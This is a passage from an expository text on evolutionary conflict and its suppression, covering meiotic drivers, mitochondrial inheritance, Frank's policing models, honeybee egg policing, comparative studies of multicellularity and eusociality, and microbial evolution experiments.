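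In Scott and West's model, both cheating and suppression reduce the organism's fitness. A "trait distorter" gains by shifting some trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its young, away from the value that is best for the organism as a whole. A suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's fitness by less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces fitness by 1 per cent, a distorter that reduces it by 0.5 per cent can persist, but one that reduces it by 10 per cent is suppressed and then disappears.

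Mild distorters may evolve into stronger ones, because a stronger version usually has higher transmission and selection favours it until the extra harm to the organism outweighs that gain. By then the distorter will often harm the organism more than suppressing it would. Scott and West expect suppression to do little harm, since a cell can silence a gene before making any protein from it.

Suppressors still take time to arise. Scott and West use Leigh's word "cabal" for the genes that would gain from a given distortion. Let θ be the cabal's share of the genome, and *D* the distortion that one unsuppressed distorter causes. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over long periods is roughly

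*D* × θ / (1 − θ)

Only the genes on a woman's X chromosomes and in her mitochondria, about 4 per cent of her genome, would gain if she had more daughters than sons. The average distortion towards daughters would then also be about 4 per cent of *D*. Genome size and the overall mutation rate don't affect this average, because an increase in either speeds up the arrival of distorters and suppressors equally.

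The model leaves out drivers that gain without changing a trait of the organism, including many sperm killers. Theory suggests that these should also be short-lived, but some have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. *Ancient gene drives* describes this puzzle, and *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* (Madgwick and Wolf, 2021) offers a possible answer by modeling what happens to a suppressor when the driver uses a poison and an antidote.

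A suppressor gene elsewhere in the genome could switch off both the driver's poison and its antidote. If the driver acts among finished sperm, a sperm that inherits both the driver and the suppressor makes no antidote and dies from the poison of sperm that inherited the driver alone. In the model, this kind of suppressor never spreads, even when suppression does no other harm. A suppressor that blocks only the poison can spread, because it leaves the antidote in place. If the cell makes the poison before meiosis, both kinds can spread, since the suppressor is always in the same cell as the driver. Drivers that act between the two divisions of meiosis are the hardest to suppress.

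So Crow's "always" does not hold for every kind of suppressor. Even when most of the genome would be better off without the driver, suppression evolves only if a mutation arises in that majority that stops the driver and leaves more copies of itself as a result.

Some suppressors gain a transmission advantage of their own. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes a yeast gene that makes an antidote but no poison. The antidote saves only the spores that inherit the gene.

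Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, found that suppressors spread faster the closer they are to the driver's position on the chromosome. A suppressor next to the driver's rival is usually inherited with it, so protecting the rival also helps the suppressor spread. This complicates the idea of a neutral majority, since some of the best-placed suppressors are on the losing chromosome. But the stronger the drive, the more likely the suppressor is to come from an unlinked gene.

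### Inheritance from one parent

Mitochondria multiply inside the cell, and meiosis does not give each of them an equal chance of transmission. If both parents supplied mitochondria, every offspring would start with two unrelated lineages in the same cells. A lineage that multiplied faster could displace the other even if it made the cell work less well.

Most animals avoid this contest by inheriting mitochondria only from the mother. This transmission is unequal, since the father's mitochondria leave no descendants, but it prevents conflict between the two lineages because neither can change the result by multiplying faster. It also raises relatedness among the offspring's mitochondria, from 0.5 to 1 if the two lineages would have been equally common. In Frank's model without policing, a group wastes half its potential output when relatedness is 0.5 and none when it is 1. Mutants can still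 arise within the mother's lineage and compete there.

The geneticist Rolf Hoekstra pointed out a problem with using this to explain how one-parent inheritance evolved. A host gene that excludes the father's mitochondria creates conditions in which mitochondria evolve restraint, but this takes many generations, so the host that excludes them today doesn't benefit. Frank describes two ways the host could benefit immediately. Excluding the father's mitochondria may also keep out harmful parasites that would enter with them. Or organelles may compete harder as soon as they encounter unrelated organelles, so a host that prevents mixing avoids that competition.

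One-parent inheritance also creates a new conflict. Sons don't pass on their mitochondria, so a mitochondrial variant that makes its host produce more daughters can spread even if the host has fewer offspring in total. This is why mitochondria are part of the cabal in the sex-ratio example.

Hosts can control other partners in similar ways. Many insects inherit helpful bacteria through the mother's eggs. If the host sets aside a random sample of its bacteria for the eggs early in development, the rest are like a body's soma. Frank also describes an experiment by Bot and colleagues on ants that grow fungus for food. The ants always tended fungus from their own colony but chewed up fungus from some other colonies. Mixed strains may fight each other and produce less food, which would explain why selection favours ants that keep foreign strains out.

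### A model of policing

In Frank's earlier model, *z* was an individual's competitiveness and *Z* the average in its group. His policing model adds *a*, the effort that an individual puts into policing, and *A*, the group's average effort. *A* is also the fraction of competition that policing suppresses. An individual's fitness is

*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*) × [*A* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]

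| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 − *ca* − *dz* | The individual's vigour after it has paid for policing (*c* per unit of effort) and for competing (*d* per unit) |
| *A* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z* | Its share of the group's resources, compared with the average. Members divide a fraction *A* equally and compete for the rest |
| 1 − (1 − *A*)*Z* | The group's total resources, which shrink only through the competition that policing fails to suppress |

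If *A* is 1, every member gets the same share however hard it competes, and the group loses nothing to competition, which is Leigh's argument in algebraic form. If *A* is 0 and competing costs nothing, the formula reduces to the earlier model, in which competitiveness settles at 1 − *r* and the group's output at *r*.

To see when policing can start, suppose that nobody polices, that competing is free (*d* = 0), and that a new variant makes its bearers police by a tiny amount *e*. A bearer loses a fraction *ce* of its vigour. Because relatives in the group tend to carry the variant too, average policing rises by *re*. The group's output then rises from *r* to *r* + *re*(1 − *r*), which is a gain of *e*(1 − *r*) as a fraction of what it was. The gain is larger than the cost when

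*r* < 1 − *c*

At a cost of *c* = 0.5, a bearer that puts 1 per cent of effort into policing loses 0.5 per cent of its vigour. In a group of ten unrelated individuals, where *r* is 0.1, output rises by 0.9 per cent, so the bearer gains overall. In a group with an *r* of 0.8, output rises by only 0.2 per cent, which is less than the bearer loses. The less related group wastes so much that even a small reduction in waste noticeably benefits everyone in it, including the individual that did the policing.

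Low relatedness can favour policing, even though policing is costly and benefits the group. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, separated two effects of relatedness with a genetic model of full-sibling and half-sibling families. At any given level of competition, selection favours policing more strongly among full siblings, because more of the benefit goes to others that carry the policing gene. But half-siblings evolve to compete harder, so policing has more competition to prevent, and this effect can outweigh the first.

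Brandvain and Wade also doubt that many species reach the end state that Frank's model predicts. In their model, different combinations of policing and competitiveness can have the same fitness, so police and "civilians" can coexist for a very long time. Reaching the end state takes on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate, or about ten billion generations at one relevant mutation per 100,000 gene copies.

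In Frank's equation, for the group of ten strangers with *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0, selection stops favouring more policing once policing suppresses about 89 per cent of competition. Average fitness is then about 0.28, compared with 0.1 without policing. In a clone, where nobody competes and nobody needs to police, average fitness would be 1. Policing therefore makes a group of strangers much more productive, but the policing itself uses up a good deal of what the group gains from reduced competition.

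Average competitiveness in the policed group rises from 0.9 to 4.5, because an extra unit of competition destroys a smaller fraction of a more productive group's output, so selection restrains it less. If policing suddenly stopped, competition at that level would wipe out the group's entire output. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it burst at the surface. If competing takes substantial effort, however, strong policing can make that effort a waste, and competitiveness may fall.

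Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, argue more generally that biological controls often limit a conflict's expression without removing its source. They cite single-cell founding and the separation of germline from soma as rare exceptions because both change the conditions that give rise to conflict.

When group members differ in strength, the stronger ones do most of the policing. The same effort takes a smaller fraction of their resources, and they can control others more easily. They also gain more from a productive group if they do most of its reproducing. Frank found that individuals with slightly more resources policed much more, while those with slightly fewer soon stopped policing altogether.

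### Punishment that pays off later

In the policing model, the group's output rises as soon as somebody polices. Punishment that brings no immediate benefit is harder to explain, and Frank models it as a game with two periods. In the first, some members act selfishly and others cooperate, and cooperators can give up some of their own fitness to expel selfish members. In the second, the remaining members behave as before, but fewer of them are selfish.

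Let *d* now be the cost of cooperating, *c* the cost of punishing, and *K* the importance of the second period relative to the first. Punishment can spread from zero when

*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*) / (1 − *d*)

With *d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.1 and two equally important periods (*K* = 1), punishment spreads if *c* is below 0.8. If the second period matters a quarter as much, *c* has to be below 0.2. If there is no second period, punishment cannot spread. Low relatedness again helps punishment spread, because there are more selfish members to expel.

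A cooperator that leaves punishment to others benefits equally from the improved group without doing any of the work. Theorists call this second-order defection. In Frank's model, the punisher gets part of the benefit because it lives in the group it has improved. That share is largest in small groups and in groups of relatives. In a large group of strangers it is close to zero, so punishers need some other incentive.

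### Why honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs

Selection can favour policing among honeybee workers even if it does not increase the colony's output. In bees, ants and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker that has never mated can have sons. The colony raises a limited number of males, so a worker's son usually takes the place of one of the queen's sons.

We can compare the two kinds of male by the chance that a given worker shares a random gene in each by descent. A queen's son gets all his genes from the queen, and the worker got half of the queen's genes, so the chance for a queen's son is 1/2.

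Another worker's son gets all his genes from his mother, who got half of hers from the queen and half from her own father:

- If the gene came from the queen, our worker has it with a chance of 1/2. This route contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- If it came from the father, our worker has it only if she has the same father. Let *n* be the queen's effective number of mates, defined so that two of her daughters share a father with a chance of 1/*n*. A male has only one set of chromosomes and passes on all of it, so daughters with the same father share all his genes. This route contributes 1/2 × 1/*n* = 1/(2*n*).

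The worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is therefore 1/4 + 1/(2*n*). (Some biologists halve all these values because males have only one set of chromosomes, which does not affect the comparison.)

| Effective number of mates | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the queen has mated once, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers, so on relatedness alone she should not destroy her sisters' eggs. If the queen's number of mates, *n*, is above 2, the worker passes on more of her genes when the queen's sons replace her sisters' sons. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and their workers do destroy one another's eggs.

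This assumes that every worker's son displaces exactly one of the queen's. If he displaces fewer, selection favors policing less strongly. If the queen has mated with ten males, each worker's son must displace at least 0.6 of a queen's son on average for selection to favor policing. If he displaces only half of one, relatedness alone cannot favor policing, however many males the queen mates with. But selection could favor policing even when the queen has mated with only one male, if egg-laying by workers made the colony less productive.

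Frank stresses that this kind of policing only moves reproduction from one class of individuals to another. The colony would become more productive if workers responded by laying less and working more, but when he wrote in 2003, there was no direct evidence that they did. He cites Bourke's suggestion that colony size could drive such a change. In a small colony, a strong worker may be able to intimidate the others and lay eggs anyway. In a large one she cannot, and she also has little chance of ever replacing the queen, so selection favours workers that give up the ability to reproduce and specialise in their jobs.

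### Who polices the police

A honeybee worker's relatedness to her own sons is 1 on the same scale, twice her relatedness to the queen's sons. She therefore gains by laying eggs as well as by destroying other workers' eggs. Thousands of other workers gain by destroying hers, so policing works without a separate police force, even though every worker that polices could also lay eggs.

The same combination occurs among plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many plasmids produce an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues, 2013) treats producing the inhibitor and responding to it as separate traits. A plasmid can produce the inhibitor but respond to it only weakly, so it slows the others and copies itself faster.

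Nothing inside the cell penalises a disobedient plasmid. But disobedient plasmids multiply until they slow the cell's growth, and in this model they cannot move to another cell. Cells with obedient plasmids divide faster and come to outnumber the rest. Kentzoglanakis and colleagues expect this to work if plasmids rarely or never move between cells, each new cell gets its plasmids from one parent cell or very few, and there are far more cells than plasmids per cell. Competition between groups of plasmids thus restrains the police, under much the same conditions that restrain cheaters in multicellular bodies.

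Specialised enforcers pose a harder problem, because those strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to take what they want and do nothing in return. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) models producers who meet in pairs and decide whether to cooperate. Enforcers tax them and can punish those who don't cooperate. The enforcers then meet in pairs, and each can attack the other to seize its tax revenue.

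In the model, a reputation system solves this problem. An enforcer stays in good standing if it punishes every producer that defects, spares every producer that cooperates, and attacks other enforcers only when they are in bad standing. An enforcer that breaks these rules loses its good standing for several rounds, and the others attack it. An enforcer that fails to attack an offender also loses its standing, so the enforcers don't need another layer of police above them.

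Full cooperation can be stable if the players interact for long enough and two conditions hold. First, an enforcer must lose more than twice as much from an attack as from gathering information or punishing a producer, whichever loss is larger. Second, a producer must lose more from punishment than it saves, after tax, by not cooperating.

A second stable outcome always exists, in which producers never cooperate and enforcers collect taxes, never punish anybody and always attack each other. Mohlin and colleagues simulated how strategies spread when individuals tend to switch to whichever is doing well. When information costs were low and cooperation brought large benefits, cooperators and honest enforcers came to dominate. When benefits were smaller and costs were higher, defectors and predatory enforcers came to dominate, even though both conditions for stable cooperation still held.

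## Comparisons across species

The models show how each mechanism could reduce conflict, but not which mechanisms mattered when cells first formed bodies or insects first formed colonies. Biologists can't rerun those events, but they can compare living species to check whether the ones that form groups in a certain way are also the ones that made a transition.

Species are not independent pieces of evidence. Every mammal grows from a single cell and can live only as a body, but all mammals inherited both traits from a common ancestor, so thousands of mammal species are evidence of only one event. To control for shared ancestry, biologists place the species on their family tree and count how often two traits changed together. The number of separate changes matters most, and it is usually far smaller than the number of species. Biologists can also use the tree to estimate what the ancestors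 were like, and sometimes which trait changed first.

This kind of comparison cannot prove that one trait caused the other, because a third trait may have changed at the same time. It also covers only surviving species. Bourke points out that lineages in which conflict became overwhelming may have died out, so the low conflict in living species can make conflict look less important than it was.

### Cells that stay together and cells that gather

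*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) uses data on 168 species from 17 of about 25 independent origins of multicellularity. In 149 of the species, a group forms when daughter cells stay with their parent cell, so its members are clones. In the other 19, separate cells gather into a group and may differ genetically. The paper also classifies species by whether they are obligately multicellular, meaning that they cannot complete their life cycle as single cells. Mammals are obligately multicellular, but the slime mould *Dictyostelium* is not, because its cells can live apart for many generations.

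Nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups had become obligately multicellular, compared with none of the 5 lineages whose cells gather. If the nine obligate lineages were scattered at random among the 17, the chance that all nine would be clonal is about 0.9 per cent. Under the study's statistical model, which uses the whole family tree, a coincidence is even less likely. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types on average and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups contained about 100 times as many cells, but with so few independent origins, that difference could be due to chance.

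Cells that gather into a group can still be very close relatives. In natural groups of *Dictyostelium discoideum*, average relatedness is about 0.98. In Frank's model without policing, a group with that relatedness loses only 2 per cent of its output. Fisher and colleagues take the absence of obligate multicellularity in lineages whose cells gather as a sign that full clonality is especially important. Keeping the ability to reproduce alone benefits a cell that may end up among unrelated cells, but not one in a clone.

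Another possible explanation is that cells that gather must first live apart, so they need to feed and divide on their own whether or not they later conflict. Fisher and colleagues answer that gathering could still become a compulsory stage of every life cycle, but that no species in their data has evolved this. Their answer is reasonable, but five lineages are a small sample for inferring why none has.

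The main analysis assumes that relatedness influences the other traits and does not itself evolve. A second analysis without either assumption produced the same associations. The correlation is therefore robust, but the direction of causation still rests on theory and experiments.

### Bodies without an early germline

Clonal growth does not explain why some obligately multicellular species have a few cells and others have billions. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, examined whether two further controls on conflict could explain the difference. They recorded whether every generation starts from a single cell and whether the germline separates early in 138 species. They counted the separation as early if no adult stem cell can produce both germ cells and ordinary body cells.

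All the plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae in the data form their germline late, and so do the earliest-branching animals. Only five groups in the data form it early: some volvocine algae, vertebrates and their close relatives, molluscs, segmented worms, and the large group that includes insects and roundworms.

The easiest way to recognise an early germline is to remove it. If an experimenter removes the germline's precursor cells from an eight-cell embryo of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. Some starfish, by contrast, can regrow their gonads. Sponges, the freshwater polyp *Hydra* and planarian flatworms keep stem cells throughout life that can become germ cells or body cells, as Howe and colleagues describe in their earlier review of animals. Corals also lack an early germline, which was one point in favour of the mitochondrial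 theory.

An oak tree therefore grows large without the early germline separation that Leo Buss thought large bodies needed. Early separation is not necessary for a major transition, or for a large body with many tissues. It isn't sufficient for complexity either, since the volvocine algae that evolved it remained simple.

An early germline may still have helped animals evolve more types of cell. Species with an early germline had more cell types than other species with a similar number of cells, but this association disappeared when the analysis left out animals. In these data, the early germline also appears to have evolved only once among animals, although studies with more animal species suggest several origins. If it evolved only once, any other trait that arose on the same branch could explain the extra cell types equally well. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin suggest one explanation unrelated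 to cheating: cells that no longer have to be able to produce a whole body, including its germ cells, may be freer to specialise.

Starting every generation from a single cell made no detectable difference to the number of cells or cell types. This is compatible with the finding on clonal groups, because a species can grow by cell division and still skip the single-cell stage for many generations. For example, a plant that spreads by runners may also make seeds occasionally, and each of its branches grows from one or a few stem cells, which tends to sort mutant cells into separate branches. The comparison could also have missed a weak effect. Species with no published reports of budding or splitting were counted as always starting from one cell, but for little-studied species, there may be no reports only because nobody has looked.

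Lacking these controls has some drawbacks. Plants pass on more new mutations per generation than species with an early germline. Some planarian flatworms reproduce only by splitting in two, and they carry more varied mitochondria than populations that reproduce sexually, so selection inside the body has more variation to act on. Yet such worms have been kept in laboratories for decades and seem to function as well as the sexual ones.

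### Queens with one mate

Cells in a body have a single founding cell in common. The nearest equivalent in an insect colony is a founding pair that stays exclusive for life. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, argues that sterile castes arose only in families of this kind. (Eusociality is the biologists' word for societies in which some members largely give up breeding to help rear the young of others.)

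In such a family, as in the earlier termite example, a worker is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. (In ants, bees and wasps, her relatedness to siblings averages 0.5, with 0.75 for sisters and 0.25 for brothers.) The mother's commitment to one mate has to last, because a worker that has lost the ability to breed cannot switch to raising her own offspring if her mother takes a new mate and starts producing half-siblings. A termite queen stays with her king, and queens of ants, bees and wasps mate only at the start of adult life.

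The biologist E. O. Wilson had proposed the opposite order, in which insects first formed societies because living in a group was safer or more productive, and close kinship was a consequence. Hughes and three colleagues tested the two views in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (2008). They collected data on the mating habits of 267 species of ants, bees and wasps, covering eight of the nine independent origins of eusociality in that group, and reconstructed the habits of the ancestors. In all eight lineages, the ancestral queen most likely mated with a single male. The least certain case was a large group of wasps that includes hornets and paper wasps, where the reconstruction gave a probability of about 4 per cent that the ancestral queen mated with multiple males.

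According to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson objected that the data omit many lineages that never became eusocial. This matters because the result means little if nearly all solitary bees and wasps also mate once. If 90 per cent of possible ancestors mated once, all eight would have done so by chance 43 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent if only half did. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved along with it.

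Their second test avoids this problem because it compares only eusocial species. In some of these species, workers can still mate and could in principle become queens, while in others they have lost that ability. Queens had an effective number of mates above two only in species whose workers could no longer mate, and the family tree suggests that the workers' loss came first or at the same time. Kin selection predicts this order, because a queen that takes many mates gives workers a reason to leave and breed if they still can. Once they cannot, she can take more mates without losing her workforce.

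Queens that mate with several males may have healthier colonies. The 2022 review by Howe and colleagues cites evidence that genetic diversity can help insect colonies resist parasites and divide labour more efficiently. A parasite that can infect one worker can probably infect her close relatives too. The daughters of a honeybee queen have an average relatedness of 0.75 if she mated once, but 0.3 if she had ten equally successful mates. Slime moulds can also benefit from mixing. When several clones of *Dictyostelium* join, the resulting "slug", the crawling stage before the fruiting body, is larger and can travel further than the slugs each clone would form alone.

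Honeybees therefore get the benefits of diversity at the price of more potential conflict.

### Policing in wasps and bees

Workers that can no longer mate can still lay eggs, but in most species with policing, few do. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues) reports that roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of honeybee workers and 1 per cent of common wasp workers have active ovaries. In a honeybee colony with 30,000 workers, that would be 3 to 30 bees.

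Such restraint could be voluntary, or other workers could enforce it. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the predictions of these two explanations. If workers hold back for the sake of relatives, fewer should have active ovaries in species where workers are more closely related. If policing makes laying pointless, fewer should have active ovaries in species where nestmates destroy workers' eggs more effectively. They measured effectiveness by how likely a worker's egg was to be killed compared with a queen's egg.

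A smaller share of workers had active ovaries in species with more effective policing, with a correlation of −0.94. The share was larger in species with higher relatedness, with a correlation of 0.82, which is the opposite of what voluntary restraint predicts. The significance levels that Wenseleers and Ratnieks report for these correlations correspond to a sample of ten species.

The reversal fits the earlier calculation for honeybees, in which less closely related workers gain more by destroying one another's eggs. But because relatedness and policing vary together, ten species are too few to separate their effects completely. These species also already had workers, so the result explains why those workers lay so few eggs, but not how a worker caste first evolved.

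### How much was left to suppress

West and colleagues conclude from the comparative evidence that, in transitions that joined members of the same species, the way groups formed was the main thing that reduced conflict. Obligate multicellularity arose only in clones and obligate eusociality only in monogamous families, where helpers had little reason to compete over whether to help. They argue that active repression of competition played a limited role, partly because each further bit of policing usually brings a smaller benefit, so selection tends to stop short of complete control. In Frank's model of ten strangers, selection stopped increasing policing once it suppressed about 89 per cent of competition.

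West and colleagues make a large exception for policing in ants, bees and wasps. A worker in these groups is more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers, so even a strictly monogamous colony has a conflict over who produces the males. They argue that monogamy can take such a species as far as obligate eusociality, but that the species needs a further step to complete the major transition. One such step is for queens to start mating with several males, which favours policing at this stage but hinders the earlier evolution of obligate eusociality.

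Boomsma goes further in a 2022 book, which Bourke summarises. In Boomsma's account, a transition starts from a closed family, which no new genes enter after the founding pair has mated. If selection then favours helping for many generations in a row, whole cohorts of young evolve into permanent helpers. At that point there is no conflict to suppress. Later conflicts concern how the colony divides its resources, for example between sons and daughters, and leave its basic unity intact.

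On the other side, Foster and Ratnieks (2001) cite Frank for the view that mutual policing was important in the rise of biological complexity. Ågren, Davies and Foster titled a 2019 paper *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*. In a later editorial, Ågren and colleagues complain that biologists have often played down conflict and its resolution, and they agree with Bourke that bodies could start without conflict only because earlier transitions had resolved other conflicts.

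Part of this disagreement is about terminology. For example, Bourke lists the inheritance of mitochondria from one parent as a way of resolving conflict. West and colleagues describe the same kind of inheritance as a feature of how the group forms, which leaves no competition to repress. Both descriptions are accurate, because the host restricts which mitochondria can found the next generation by excluding the father's.

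West and colleagues see a bigger role for enforcement when partners of different species meet anew in each generation. Legumes, for example, give more resources to the root bacteria that supply more nitrogen. But West and colleagues doubt that such sanctions can suppress competition enough for a major transition, and none of their example partnerships has undergone one.

### Three decisions for a future worker

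Bourke argues against Boomsma's view of insect colonies by separating three decisions that a young female in a monogamous family might face. The table uses the values for termites, in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes.

| Decision | If she takes the worker's role | If she does not | Who might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an adult, stay and help or leave and breed | Siblings (0.5) | Own offspring (0.5) | Nobody, as far as other workers are concerned |
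| As a larva, become a worker or a queen | A sibling's offspring (0.25) | Own offspring (0.5) | The adults in the colony |
| As a worker, give up or keep the ability to replace the queen | Siblings (0.5) | Own offspring (0.5) | The queen and the other workers |

The first decision is the one on which Boomsma and West and colleagues concentrate.

The second is different because a colony needs a certain number of workers. If one larva becomes a queen, another female has to become a worker in her place. The larva is therefore choosing between her own offspring and a sister's. Her relatedness to a sister's offspring is 0.25 in termites and 0.375 in ants, bees and wasps. The adults have no preference about which larvae become queens, since they are equally related to all of them. Bourke thinks that adults often kept this conflict from breaking out.

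In the third decision, the worker herself is again indifferent as long as the queen stays alive and fertile, but the others are not. If a daughter takes over, the old queen gets grandoffspring (relatedness 0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and the other workers get nieces and nephews (0.25, or 0.375 in ants, bees and wasps) instead of siblings (0.5). None of these conflicts arise in a clone, because its members are genetically identical.

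Workers would have had the most to gain from replacing the queen in the small colonies in which eusociality began. Queens in small colonies have shorter lives relative to their workers, and each worker has fewer rivals to succeed her. Bourke therefore expects early workers to have kept the ability to mate until they had little chance of using it. Larger colonies reduced that chance and so reduced conflict, which may also have made them more productive and helped them grow further.

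*Eusociality through conflict dissolution* (González-Forero and Peña, 2021) models another way a colony could start with conflict and end without it. A daughter's relatedness to herself is 1, and to a full sister it is 0.5. She therefore gains from giving up breeding only if this lets her mother raise more than two extra daughters, while her mother gains if it lets her raise more than one. If the number is 1.5, selection favours both mothers that induce daughters to help, for example with chemical signals, and daughters that resist.

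If the mother's fertility cannot evolve, resistance can spread until helping disappears. But a mother with helpers may evolve to lay more eggs, because helpers reduce the harm that extra eggs do to her survival or that of her young. Each helper then makes a bigger difference. Once the number passes two, daughters gain by helping and selection no longer favours resistance. In this model, the conflict ends when helping becomes productive enough, so nobody has to suppress it permanently.

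### Where a transition begins

The dispute is partly about facts. A worker can replace the queen only if she mates with a male from outside the family, so Boomsma's closed families would rule out the third conflict. Evolutionary trees give some support to his prediction that colonies with permanent worker castes did not descend from open societies. Bourke doubts that the first families were closed. Females of many solitary bees and wasps mate while they are still attached to a nest, and in eusocial species without a permanent worker caste, daughters often mate outside and replace the queen. Workers of bumblebees and some wasps still have the organ in which a queen stores sperm, although they belong to lineages with a permanent worker caste. Such leftovers would be surprising if workers had become fully sterile in a single step, but they are only indirect evidence about families that lived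 more than a hundred million years ago.

The claim that later conflicts leave a colony's unity intact is also empirical, and Bourke has direct evidence against it. When too many larvae develop into queens, the colony has fewer workers. Workers that expect to lay their own eggs may change how much they work, and in some bee and wasp species they kill the queen.

Other parts of the dispute depend on how researchers define the beginning and end of a transition. Boomsma considers it to have happened once helpers are permanently committed to their role, so honeybee policing, in which workers destroy one another's eggs, is a later elaboration. West and colleagues also require conflict to be negligible, so policing can complete the transition. Bourke treats the transition as a process that ends when the group is as integrated as it will become, which makes policing part of it. All three could agree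 on every fact about when policing began.

Whether naked mole-rat colonies have made a major transition depends on the definition. By Boomsma's criteria they are societies and have not, because they take in mates from outside and have no permanently distinct worker caste. Bourke regards them as having a degree of individuality close to an organism's, because breeders and helpers cannot produce young without each other and work together to dig, defend and forage in an elaborate tunnel system.

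## Evolution experiments in the laboratory and in software

Experiments on organisms that reproduce quickly can test causes that comparisons between species only suggest. Researchers can form groups of microbes or self-copying programs in different ways, let them evolve for tens or hundreds of generations, and see in which groups cheaters spread.

### Fungal colonies that merge

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, did this with the mould *Neurospora crassa*. A colony of the fungus is a network of threads, and nuclei can move freely through parts of it. When compatible colonies touch, their threads fuse and their nuclei share one body. The units that cooperate or cheat are therefore mainly nuclei.

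The experiment had two treatments with eight lines each. One used a standard laboratory strain, whose colonies can fuse, and the other used a mutant whose colonies cannot. All eight lines in a treatment descended from a single spore. The researchers spread about two million asexual spores over a few square centimetres of growth medium, let them grow for three or four days, and moved 1 per cent of the new spores to a fresh tube. They did this 31 times, which corresponds to at least 205 generations.

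Spore yield fell in all eight lines that could fuse, to about a third of the ancestor's on average. It did not change significantly in the lines that could not fuse.

Every fusing line ended up with at least two types of fungus. When grown alone, one type produced about as many spores as the ancestor, and another produced far fewer (in one case 64 times fewer). The researchers then mixed each type with the ancestor at a ratio of one to nine. All but three of the low-yield types gained a larger share of the spores, mostly by reducing the ancestor's output and only slightly by producing more spores themselves. Crosses with the ancestor suggested that a single mutation was enough to make a cheater.

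Both treatments passed through single cells at every transfer, because each spore is one cell. But in the fusing lines, the spores merged soon after germinating, so each tube held one colony with about two million founders. A cheating nucleus could then use threads that other nuclei had helped to build. In the other lines, a cheating spore had to build its own colony, and a poor colony produced few spores.

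Common ancestry did not protect the fusing lines either. Their nuclei were identical at the start, but mutants arose, as they do in an animal's body. Founding each group from a single cell keeps such mutants in check only as long as the groups also reproduce separately.

The design made the contrast as sharp as possible because each fusing tube held only one colony, so competition between colonies could not offset the cheaters' gains. The between-group term in Price's equation was therefore zero. Wild *Neurospora* rarely faces such conditions because its recognition genes restrict fusion to close relatives.

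The two treatments also used different strains, so something other than fusion could have caused the difference. To check this, Bastiaans and colleagues had two of the cheaters compete against a strain that was nearly identical to their ancestor but incompatible with them. The cheaters no longer had a significant advantage. Judging by their poor yields alone, they should have lost, but they did not. They may have fed on enzymes that their neighbours released or on the contents of cells that died when incompatible threads met.

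This may also be why low-yield types appeared in three of the eight lines that could not fuse. They made up 4, 12 and 48 per cent of the spores sampled after 31 transfers, and 10, 28 and 53 per cent after 41. The researchers did not test whether these types were cheaters, and the low yields were statistically significant only under the less strict of two tests. Still, their growing share is a reason not to conclude that keeping colonies separate stops cheating completely.

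By the 41st transfer, cheaters had taken over only one of the eight fusing lines and made up between 5 and 38 per cent of each of the other seven. In one of these seven, the researchers found that the cheater had an advantage only when rare, so cooperators could persist alongside it.

### Slime moulds that gather

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* offers a similar test. When its starving cells gather into a fruiting body, about a fifth of them die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores on top. A lineage can cheat by forming more than its share of the spores.

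*Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with 24 lines, all started from one clone. In each of 31 rounds, researchers mixed a million spores thoroughly, so that any new mutant would mostly meet cells without its mutation. As with *Neurospora*, cheating evolved despite the single-clone start, and after about 290 generations 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in one line 69 per cent could not.

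Walker and colleagues then sequenced the evolved lines and found single-letter changes in 29 genes. Each gene had one such change except *grlG*, which had ten, as well as five larger alterations. So many independent changes in one gene suggest that selection favoured disabling it. The mutants probably spread by cheating. Earlier evidence had linked *grlG* to hunting bacteria, which the amoebae do while they live apart, so the mutants could instead have spread by feeding better. But in a parallel experiment without the multicellular stage, mutants that could not form fruiting bodies hardly increased, so their advantage seems to arise after the cells gather.

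Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) got a different result with wild strains in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*. They mixed eight strains and took them through ten rounds of feeding and gathering. Twelve populations started each round at low density, where neighbouring cells were usually relatives, and twelve started at high density. Average relatedness within fruiting bodies was 0.82 in the low-density populations and 0.31 in the high-density ones.

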